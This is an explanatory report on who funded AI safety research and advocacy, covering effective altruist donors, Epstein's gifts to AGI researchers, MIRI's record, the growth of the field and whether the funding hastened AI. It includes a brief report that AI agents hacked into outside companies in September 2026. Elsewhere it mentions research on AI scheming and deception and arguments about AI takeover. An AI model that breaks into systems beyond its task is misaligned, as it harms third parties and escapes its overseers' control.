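Donors have also funded people who work in government. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding fellows, through the nonprofit Horizon Institute for Public Service, who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics feared that these fellows would steer lawmakers towards remote catastrophes and away from harms that AI was already causing. Scientific societies had already placed fellows in Congress for decades, but those societies have thousands of members, while most of Open Philanthropy's money came from one couple.

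A similar complaint comes from the right. Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, includes groups linked to effective altruism in what he calls the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Sacks thinks these groups are pushing for rules that would make the United States less competitive.

The donors' best defence is that for many years hardly anyone else would fund the field. Funding one subject also doesn't necessarily take money from another. If Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna had never heard of AI risk, they would probably have spent more on malaria or farm animal welfare, and the workers DAIR studies would be no better off. Other donors can back other views. DAIR opened in 2021 with $3.7 million from foundations including Ford, MacArthur and the Kapor Center. The Kapor Center's founder, Mitch Kapor,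 had paid for the Foresight Institute's sister organisations thirty years earlier.

This defence works better for money than for attention, because a congressional committee can hold only a limited number of hearings. However, the donors' worry is no longer unusual. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Two decades of donor-funded conferences, research and open letters may have helped spread that fear, but so may warnings from people who run AI companies, and nobody has separated the two effects.

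### Private power with a tax deduction

Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who studies how philanthropy affects democracy, objects to donors' power regardless of their opinions. In Michigan Public's *Philanthropy in science has little oversight. Jeffrey Epstein exploited that* (2026), he calls philanthropy "a significant form of power in a society" and says it lacks scrutiny because it lacks transparency. Donors don't answer to voters, who can remove a government that wastes research money, or to customers, who can leave a company. By some estimates, philanthropy supplies at least a fifth of the money for scientific research at American institutions.

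Other taxpayers also bear part of the cost. Suppose an American in the top tax bracket in 2026 owns shares worth $1 million that originally cost almost nothing. Selling them would leave $762,000 after federal tax. Giving them to a public charity avoids the $238,000 in tax and earns a deduction worth up to $350,000. The donor is then $412,000 worse off than after a sale but has directed $1 million, and the Treasury has lost up to $588,000. (A donor can deduct gifts of shares only up to 30 percent of a year's income and has five more years to use the rest, so somebody giving away most of a fortune will often get less.)

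The public chooses to subsidize charitable gifts through tax deductions, so it can reasonably ask what it is getting. The usual reply is that donors are free to spend their money on yachts and that a gift is surely better, but buying a yacht doesn't earn them a charitable deduction.

Reich himself has made a better case for the donors. In *Just Giving* (2018), he argued that foundations can take long-term risks that governments and companies avoid, because they answer to neither voters nor customers, and that the public can then adopt whatever works. Research on superhuman AI in 2005 fits this defence closely, since it was cheap, unpopular and unlikely to produce quick results. The defence is weaker now that governments and companies are interested in the subject and some donors are paying for campaigns to change the law.

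Reich's fairly mild remedy is for private universities to disclose who gives them money, how much, and what the donor intended or required. A similar rule for charities in general would reveal the anonymous Ethereum investor who gave to MIRI in 2021 and the people behind many donor-advised funds, but they could still choose what to fund. It might also deter honest donors who want privacy, which would be a loss for unpopular causes.

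Anthropic's new fund shows that the tax subsidy and the secrecy can be separate problems. Taxpayers haven't subsidised it yet, but unlike the OpenAI Foundation, it doesn't have to publish tax returns. A critic's preference between the two arrangements should therefore depend on whether they care more about the subsidy or about openness.

Leaving the subject entirely to elected governments would also have risks. Scribner reports that in September 2026 Trump told Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax". A president who believes this has little reason to fund research on preventing an AI takeover. Private donors can support that research until another government takes an interest, but they can also fund a bad idea for just as long.

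### Donors who own the companies

Tallinn and Moskovitz have both owned shares in an AI company while funding research on AI's risks, and the promised shares would put many more donors in that position.

If a study that the OpenAI Foundation paid for lowered OpenAI's value by 1 percent, the foundation would lose at least $1.3 billion, more than five times what it is expected to give to AI safety this year. The directors would not lose their own money, but they would have less to spend on medical research and everything else.

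The charities also have a conflict of interest. A group hoping for gifts from Anthropic's employees in spring 2027 might hesitate to publish a harsh report about the company a few months earlier, even if nobody asked it to hold back. In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) expects the stock market debut to send billions of dollars to effective altruism and regards Anthropic as essentially an effective altruist organisation. If Torres is right, the company and the people who are supposed to judge it belong to the same movement.

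Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy when it became the field's largest funder, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president.

A simpler suspicion is that the companies are buying goodwill. *The Fine Print of AI Philanthropy* (Pillai, 2026) points out that most AI companies are struggling to make a profit, a stage at which philanthropy usually isn't a priority. Pillai thinks they expect people to hate them for causing unemployment and for the resources their data centres use, so they give as "a form of reputation management". This seems plausible for a corporate fund announced a month before a share sale. It fits Dario Amodei less well as an individual, because he was writing about how to choose charities in 2010, long before he had a company to defend. However, a sincere gift can also improve a company's reputation.

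There is little evidence that funding has kept groups from speaking against their donors' financial interests. The Future of Life Institute called for a pause in 2023 although Tallinn owned shares in Anthropic, and MIRI, which has taken his money for years, wants the whole industry to stop. But these are two of the most outspoken groups in the field and may not be typical. Outsiders wouldn't know if a group had decided not to write a report, so the lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring.

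Donors who keep their shares can at least let people outside the industry choose the grants. Critics of the donors should disclose their interests too. Huang, for example, sells the chips that AI companies need. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) quotes a Democratic donor who calls effective altruists' claims about AI safety "bullshit" and has invested in an AI company.

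### What the Epstein files show

Epstein was a financier with no scientific training who gave money to scientists for years. He continued after pleading guilty in 2008 to procuring a child for prostitution. He died in 2019 while awaiting trial on new charges. A congressional committee released about 20,000 pages of his emails and other documents in November 2025, and the Justice Department released about three million pages on 30 January 2026, according to The Tech's *Epstein's ties with MIT further revealed in latest DOJ document release* (2026).

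Jeffrey Epstein gave much more money to famous universities than to futurists. He gave $6.5 million to Harvard's Program for Evolutionary Dynamics, according to Scientific American, and $850,000 to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology between 2002 and 2017, according to The Tech. His charity gave Humanity+ $20,000 in 2011, and the Miami Herald carried the story in 2019. Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher who has held senior positions at Humanity+, told reporters at the time that he had no desire to talk about Epstein.

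After the 2026 release, Goertzel published a statement, *Goertzel vs Epstein*, listing what he had received. He reconstructed the list mostly from the released emails and says it may be slightly off.

| Year | Amount | What it paid for |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $100,000 | A one-year research fellowship at the University of New Mexico |
| 2009 | About $62,000 | Six months' work on a book (about $50,000), a conference ($10,000) and a videographer ($2,000, given to the Singularity Institute) |
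| 2011 | $10,000 | His AGI work, through Humanity+ |
| 2013 | $50,000 | A gift through Humanity+ ($30,000) and private matching money for a Hong Kong government grant ($20,000) |
| 2014 | $70,000 | Matching money for another Hong Kong grant ($45,000) and an AI laboratory in Ethiopia ($25,000) |
| 2015 | $65,000 | Matching money for a further Hong Kong grant ($35,000) and research on longevity data ($30,000) |
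| 2016 | $3,000 | Drinks and snacks at a conference |

The list adds up to $360,000, the total he gives. He writes that about $100,000 came after Epstein's sentencing in 2008 and the rest before it, but in his list $260,000 came after and $100,000 before. He may have swapped the two figures.

Goertzel had asked for more funding. In an August 2009 email headed *Continuing our conversation*, Goertzel (2009) told Epstein which books and papers he could finish that autumn with funding. The documents on Epstein Exposed include a draft proposal from Goertzel and a colleague to Epstein's foundation for a $3 million "robotic AGI toddler". Nothing on Goertzel's list suggests that Epstein paid for it.

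Epstein's money had its largest effect as matching funds for government grants. Mycroft reviewed nearly 800 pages of the files for *Epstein funded AI pioneer, helped him get HK$8.9 million* and found that Epstein had committed at least $113,000 to Goertzel's OpenCog software. This helped Goertzel obtain at least HK$8.9 million (about US$1.1 million) in government grants, or about ten dollars of public money for each dollar Epstein committed. Mycroft found no evidence connecting Goertzel with Epstein's crimes.

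Goertzel writes that he regrets taking Epstein's money and should have investigated. He says he believed Epstein's story that political enemies had framed him, and acknowledges playing down the accusations in emails to Epstein. He also says Epstein never tried to control his research. Epstein's friendships with Marvin Minsky and Noam Chomsky, and his gifts to Harvard and MIT, made him look "odd but legit". So even a small gift with no conditions could do harm, because each respectable recipient made Epstein more acceptable to the next.

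The Singularity Institute played a small part. Yudkowsky has said that in 2009 it accepted $50,000 from Epstein on behalf of an open-source project, as the project's fiscal sponsor. This may be the $50,000 that Goertzel remembers as money for his book. According to Yudkowsky, nobody at the Institute noticed the donor's name. Goertzel, who signed one of the released emails as the Institute's director of research, knew who the donor was but may not have told the staff.

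Epstein and MIRI, the Institute's successor, were in contact again in October 2016. In an email headed *What MIRI does, and why*, Yudkowsky (2016) explained MIRI's research to Epstein and said its fundraising drive had reached only $257,000 of its $750,000 target, with 12 days to go. Epstein asked whether Yudkowsky had been "clearing my name" with Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director. Yudkowsky replied that he wasn't sure what Epstein meant, that Soares knew who Epstein was, and that he himself had been checking whether he could share unpublished information.

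MIRI said in 2019 that it had decided not to pursue a possible donation from Epstein. Yudkowsky has since said colleagues told him that Epstein offered $300,000 and that MIRI looked into him and turned the money down. If so, MIRI refused more than its fundraising drive had raised by then.

Yudkowsky thinks that charities shouldn't routinely investigate their donors, because it takes up managers' time and the police do it better. That argument is more convincing for a $50 gift from a stranger than for a gift from Epstein, whose conviction anybody could look up. Jeffrey Flier, a former dean of Harvard Medical School, told Michigan Public that big universities often save their scrutiny for the biggest donors, and Epstein often gave fairly small sums. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson vetted Epstein with little effort in 2010. When an intermediary offered him Epstein's money, he asked his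 mother, who told him to be careful, and he declined. His name still appears 26 times in the Epstein files, so being named in them proves very little by itself.

Goertzel blames the way science is funded. He says almost nobody would pay for AGI research, so he approached hundreds of possible backers, and he was struggling to pay his rent when he met Epstein. This doesn't excuse his failure to check on Epstein, but it explains why a field that depends on a few eccentric rich people is especially likely to take money from a bad one. FTX's grantees later discovered a similar risk when the company collapsed.

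### The White House against effective altruism

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for slower development after AI agents hacked into outside companies. The Trump administration responded by attacking effective altruism. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of trying to "strong arm" the military. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy.

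Curi and Caputo obtained a memo circulating in the White House that month, written by an outside political adviser to Trump. The adviser accused effective altruists of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and of building an "AI-doom pipeline". The adviser also named Dario and Daniela Amodei as builders of the movement and called their family connection to AI safety funding "the Anthropic knot". Both Amodeis say they are not effective altruists.

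There is an argument behind the insults. The administration fears that rules to slow AI would let China overtake the United States, and Forlini adds that it also worries about the stock market. The China argument deserves an answer, but it is an objection to particular rules, and it would be just as strong if taxpayers had funded the research behind them. The memo is right that effective altruists paid to build much of the AI safety movement, but that doesn't show whether the movement is mistaken about the danger.

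In October Taylor Budowich, a former White House official, circulated a remark from Amodei's 2010 post for GiveWell. Amodei had written, Olson reports, that an adult's death was "perhaps 2 or 3 times worse" than an infant's. Many people will find this repellent, though a donor choosing between a charity that mostly saves babies and one that mostly saves adults has to weigh their deaths somehow. Donors who refuse to discuss it are usually counting the deaths equally without saying so.

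The philosopher Peter Singer, who helped inspire effective altruism, defended it mainly by pointing to its work on poverty. Singer (2026) wrote in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* that GiveWell's donors had directed $1.4 billion to charities that should save more than 340,000 lives, or about $4,100 per life. That result is impressive, but it doesn't show that the same donors choose well when they fund work on AI, where nobody can count the lives saved.

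Thiel now objects to the fear of technology. In private lectures in San Francisco in autumn 2025, according to recordings obtained by the Washington Post, he said that a modern Antichrist would be a Luddite who wanted to stop all science, and he gave Yudkowsky, whose institute he had once funded, as an example. He worries that frightened people will accept a world government powerful enough to halt progress. Any body able to stop AI everywhere would need a lot of power, which is a good reason to be careful about creating one, but Thiel's argument leaves open how dangerous AI would be without such a body.

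The critics contradict each other. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. The White House memo, written from the opposite political side, presents it as hostile to ordinary Americans' values. Both views have some support, since the largest donors are billionaires and about 70 percent of effective altruists lean left, according to a 2024 survey cited by Forlini. Torres calls the movement "a dangerous cult", and the memo also portrays it as cultish, but Torres wants researchers to give up on AGI, while the administration wants American companies to develop AI faster.

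## What did the money achieve?

Donors paid a handful of people to think about superhuman AI when hardly anyone else would, and later helped turn the subject into a profession of more than a thousand people. It is much less clear that their money will make superhuman AI safer. Some critics, including people inside the movement, think its main effect was to bring superhuman AI closer.

The easiest evidence to check is what the recipients produced, such as papers, books and trained researchers. The growth of the field is also fairly easy to estimate roughly. But what a donor achieved is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the gift, which economists call the counterfactual.

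The effect of this money is hard to measure because there is no second history of AI, without the donations, to compare with ours. A charity that hands out mosquito nets can supply some villages first and compare them with villages that are still waiting. Funders also pick the applicants who look most likely to succeed, and many of those would have done well anyway or found another donor. The outcome that matters most to these donors, whether superhuman AI turns out well, is not yet known.

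### MIRI's research

Donations have funded MIRI since 2000, so it has the longest record to judge. After giving up its first aim of speeding up AI, it spent roughly 2006 to 2012 building communities of people interested in the risks of AI, according to MIRI (2024). In 2013 it turned to "agent foundations", mathematical work on what it means for a mind to have goals and act on them. In 2017 it moved most of its effort to research that involved more engineering, which it mostly kept secret.

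In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Nate Soares wrote that the team's search for a new way to build AI had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. The team had wanted to build AI that people could reliably align with human aims, without using gradient descent, the repeated small corrections with which developers train nearly all of today's systems. Soares didn't know whether the team had carried out the project badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. He also thought they were moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive.

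MIRI spent about $19.6 million on all its work between 2017 and 2020, including this project. A donor who believes in hits-based giving expects most projects to fail, and MIRI deserves credit for announcing that this one had. The secrecy did more damage than the failure. Other researchers can learn from a failed experiment if they can see what went wrong, but MIRI published so little of this one that outsiders can't tell which of Soares's explanations is right.

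MIRI did publish other work, and in 2020 it was proudest of two theories. Scott Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames" describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its surroundings. Vanessa Kosoy's "infra-Bayesianism" is about how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities you are considering. A superhuman AI would face both problems, but the theories are abstract and not closely related to the language models that companies now sell.

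### The turn to politics

In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its top priorities. It had lost hope that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, and the public had taken its warnings better than it expected. An article by Yudkowsky was the most visited page on *Time*'s website for a week. At a US Senate forum, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking attendees, including MIRI's chief executive, how likely they thought an AI doomsday was.

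MIRI now wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards superhuman AI. It wrote that such efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to work. Lisa Thiergart, a member of staff, dissented in the announcement. She thought research remained MIRI's real advantage, and that solid technical arguments aimed at regulators and AI companies would do more than philosophical ones aimed at the public.

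The main product of the new strategy so far is a book, Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It argues, roughly, that everyone will die if anyone builds superhuman AI using anything like current techniques. The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, and its endorsers ranged from the economist Ben Bernanke to the political strategist Steve Bannon. MIRI (2025) reported that several members of Congress said the book had a valuable effect on their thinking.

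Reviewers disagreed about the book, including those who share some of its worries. Transformer's *Book Review* called it a potential wake-up call that was "such a chore to read". Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found it more accessible than the authors' earlier writing but "significantly less coherent", with premises they never fully explained. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* placed it in an older argument about tactics, in which moderates think careful language keeps universities, companies and governments willing to listen, while MIRI thinks the public is tired of careful language.

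MIRI thought it was too early to judge the book's effect with confidence, which seems right. Its staff have drafted a treaty, and its chief executive has testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons, but no government has agreed to the halt it wants. It would be hard to credit MIRI with greater public concern anyway, since MIRI itself traces much of the change in 2023 to the release of ChatGPT and to warnings from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

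Donors liked the new strategy. About 350 of them gave $1.8 million in a drive at the end of 2025, and more than half were new, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). An anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. Together with matching money, these gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. They are good evidence of what donors expect from MIRI but very little evidence of what it has achieved.

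### How the field grew

By rough estimates, 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. The number doing technical research doubled to about 600. The number doing policy, campaigning and other non-technical work rose from 100 to 500, which helps explain why the field is now much more visible in politics.

These figures add up guesses about the staff of 113 organisations, and they contain mistakes. The list counts one group twice, and it gives Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley 10 people, although someone there put the number at 18. It also leaves out many academics and Chinese groups that do AI safety work without using that label. Donors didn't pay for all of this growth, since about 250 of the 1,100 people work for government bodies or for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

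The number of AI safety papers accepted at the three main machine-learning conferences rose from 9 in 2019, or 0.3 percent of the total, to 999 in 2026, or 8.3 percent. The 2026 figures exclude one of the three conferences, which is still to come. These counts come from a language model that sorted all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 using their titles and abstracts. The boundary between safety research and ordinary research on reliability is fuzzy, but no plausible way of drawing it would eliminate a hundredfold increase.

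Donors' share of the credit is harder to work out. In 2019, five of the nine papers had a link to one of the safety organisations or funders that the compilers looked for. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers they could check had such a link. The number of linked papers therefore grew 30-fold, while the number of other papers grew about 200-fold. A donor could call that a success, because the field needed charity in 2019 and now attracts researchers who can work without it.

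But the timing suggests that ChatGPT was another cause. Safety's share of the papers rose from 1.0 percent in 2022 to 4.2 percent in 2024, while effective altruist funding for the long-term future fell. ChatGPT's release at the end of 2022 gave machine-learning departments a reason to study how language models misbehave. Some of the people who responded had probably trained on earlier grants, so the money may still have helped, but the timing suggests that the field would have grown a good deal without it.

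Interpretability is the largest research subject, with 657 papers, but companies might want this work for their own reasons. A sceptic quoted in *The AI people have been right a lot* asked whether, given that incentive, the safety movement had really "moved the dial" on it. Scheming and deception by AI systems, which are much closer to what worried the Singularity Institute, account for only 34 papers in eight years.

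### What the funders found

In 2025, Coefficient Giving drew up a short list of its biggest successes. It estimated that its global health grants had saved more than 100,000 lives. For AI, it said it had "jumpstarted" the field of AI safety, beginning in 2015. The AI claim is about researchers having jobs rather than lives saved, and it does not show whether their work will prevent a disaster.

The best evidence Coefficient has published about its effect on those researchers comes from surveys it ran in 2020 and 2023. A member of its staff describes them in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* ("capacity-building" here means recruiting and training people). In the 2023 survey, Coefficient asked 329 people who worked, or seemed likely to work, on global catastrophic risks to list the four most important influences on their careers. The question was open-ended, and some people gave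 answers like "my partner".

Sixty percent listed at least one programme or organisation that Coefficient's team was funding. A quarter listed a university group, 20 percent the careers charity 80,000 Hours and 12 percent an effective altruism conference. Yudkowsky's writing came next at 11 percent, almost three times the share that listed Bostrom's. MIRI's donors paid Yudkowsky's salary for most of the time he was writing, so the people he recruited may be worth more to the field than the research the donors thought they were funding.

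Coefficient's staff member points out several weaknesses in the survey. The team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through the organisations it was assessing, and people may have thought of Coefficient's grantees because Coefficient was asking. Most of the answers concern the years from 2020 to 2022. An influence can also be important without being necessary. A student who joined a university group because she was already worried about AI might well list the group, and might have ended up in the same job without it.

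The same post includes interviews, which the staff member admits to having partly cherry-picked. They show how much the answer can vary. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research group Apollo, said it "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS", a training programme for AI safety researchers. Catherine Brewer, who now works at Coefficient, guessed that having friends at Oxford who were thinking about AI safety made her take it seriously perhaps six months sooner.

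MATS is the funders' favourite success. It grew out of a student project to which Coefficient gave $250,000 in 2019, and its first cohort had five fellows. It now takes around 100 at a time, several times a year, and reports that over 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. (Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, disclosed that his wife joined its staff in December 2025.)

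However, MATS accepts only 4 to 7 percent of applicants, so it starts with people who are unusually able and keen. A fairer test would compare the last applicants it accepted with the best ones it rejected. Suppose 80 percent of the first group and 60 percent of the second now work in AI safety. Then MATS would have added 20 people to the field for every 100 it trained, a quarter of the headline figure. Coefficient didn't include such a comparison in its letter or the post, though MATS must have most of the applicants' names.

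### Did the money speed up AI?

Some of the people whom donors trained or encouraged went on to build more powerful AI. The number seems small among MATS alumni. A comment under the Coefficient post cites a study in which 78 percent of alumni were working on alignment and 1.4 percent on making AI more capable. A later comment, apparently from someone at MATS, puts the ratio of safety jobs to capabilities jobs at eight to one. At that ratio, the programme does net harm only if one capabilities researcher adds more than eight times as much danger as one safety researcher removes. The commenter thought each safety researcher mattered far more because there are so few of them, but someone who runs such a programme would be likely to think so anyway.

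The Institute's influence on the founders of the leading AI companies is a more serious matter. Hassabis met Thiel through the Singularity Institute's 2010 Summit. *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) adds that Yudkowsky inspired one of DeepMind's founders, and that Thiel later discussed DeepMind's progress with Sam Altman. According to Alton's *The end is nigh*, Altman has credited Yudkowsky with being "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. After Google bought DeepMind, OpenAI's founders wanted to keep Google from being the only company with AGI, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. One introduction at a conference may therefore have helped bring about all three companies. The Summit had begun to make a small profit by 2010, so the Institute's donors did not pay for the introduction, even if it did hasten AI.

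The warnings may also have attracted people to building superhuman AI. Transformer calls the warnings "intoxicating" and gives OpenAI's Greg Brockman as an example. Anyone who accepts that a machine could decide the fate of humanity also accepts that such a machine is possible, and may conclude that they should build it themselves to make sure it is done responsibly.

Critics have applied the argument to particular people. Salon (2024) accuses Jaan Tallinn of playing "a crucial role in sparking and fueling the AGI race". "Sparking" seems too strong for DeepMind, where Tallinn was a small, later investor, but "fueling" is fair for Anthropic, whose first big funding round he led. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* argues that the company's founders sped up AI from the start and gave flawed safety reasons for doing so.

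### Would the companies have existed anyway?

The best reason to doubt that the donors made much difference is that Google had the money and computers to pursue AGI, and its own researchers published the transformer design in 2017. Other rich people would probably have backed competitors too, since fear of a Google monopoly would have been enough to motivate them without any fear of extinction.

How much the introduction to Thiel mattered depends partly on whether one imagines removing only Thiel or the whole movement. Without Thiel, Hassabis might have gone to Tallinn, who wanted to invest. But without the movement, Tallinn would have had no reason to be interested, and one of DeepMind's founders might have been working on something else. Hassabis's long effort to reach Thiel suggests that other backers for AGI were scarce in 2010.

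The expected acceleration is the chance that the introduction was decisive multiplied by the delay without it. If DeepMind had a one in four chance of failing without the introduction, and its failure would have delayed AGI by four years, the expected acceleration is one year. With a one in twenty chance and a one-year delay, it is 18 days. Guesses by people in the movement run from a few months to more than a decade. The high end is hard to believe, given how much money Google was already prepared to spend on AI by 2014. But 18 days looks too low, because OpenAI did more than copy Google. ChatGPT set off what the *Timeline of AI safety* calls an "arms race", which Google had been in no hurry to start.

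*The counterfactual quiet AGI timeline* imagines the world without the movement. Yudkowsky never talks to Bostrom, Hassabis or Altman, nobody takes AGI seriously, and the public discovers language models in 2025, more than two years later than it did. Its author is wary of drawing conclusions from a story, but points out that people who blame Yudkowsky or effective altruists for the race tend to assume the companies would have cared about safety regardless, when in the imagined world they might not have.

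People in the movement disagree about this. One commenter on the Coefficient post wrote that if the founding of the three companies counts as a result of capacity-building, it has probably been "strongly net negative to date". The post's author replied that anyone who blames the movement for the companies must also credit it with the wider effort to prevent catastrophe. The author doubted that the world would have gained much time without the movement, and thought it would have faced the same risks "more blindly". Another argument in the movement's defense is that chips would have kept getting cheaper in the meantime, so progress would have been even faster once somebody did scale up language models.

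The reply is fair about the accounting, but the same reasoning applies to the safety research that donors funded. If Google or someone else would have built the companies' products anyway, then perhaps someone would also have done the research once those products existed and caused problems. The growth in papers from unconnected researchers after ChatGPT suggests as much. A donor can't consistently call the harm inevitable and take credit for the good. The early safety work may still have been harder to replace than the early investment, because companies expected to profit from more capable AI and nobody expected to profit much from warning about it, though this doesn't show that the work was worth the acceleration.

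Better evidence about the dates probably exists. OpenAI's private emails and Brockman's notes came out only because Musk sued, and they are more useful than Altman's later compliment to Yudkowsky, which doesn't show what Altman would have done otherwise. Google's internal records could show how far its researchers had got with language models before OpenAI's successes forced them to hurry. If they were only months behind, the money probably sped up progress only slightly, unless they had been copying OpenAI or DeepMind all along. For DeepMind, the most useful document would be a list of the investors who turned Hassabis down in 2010, with their reasons.
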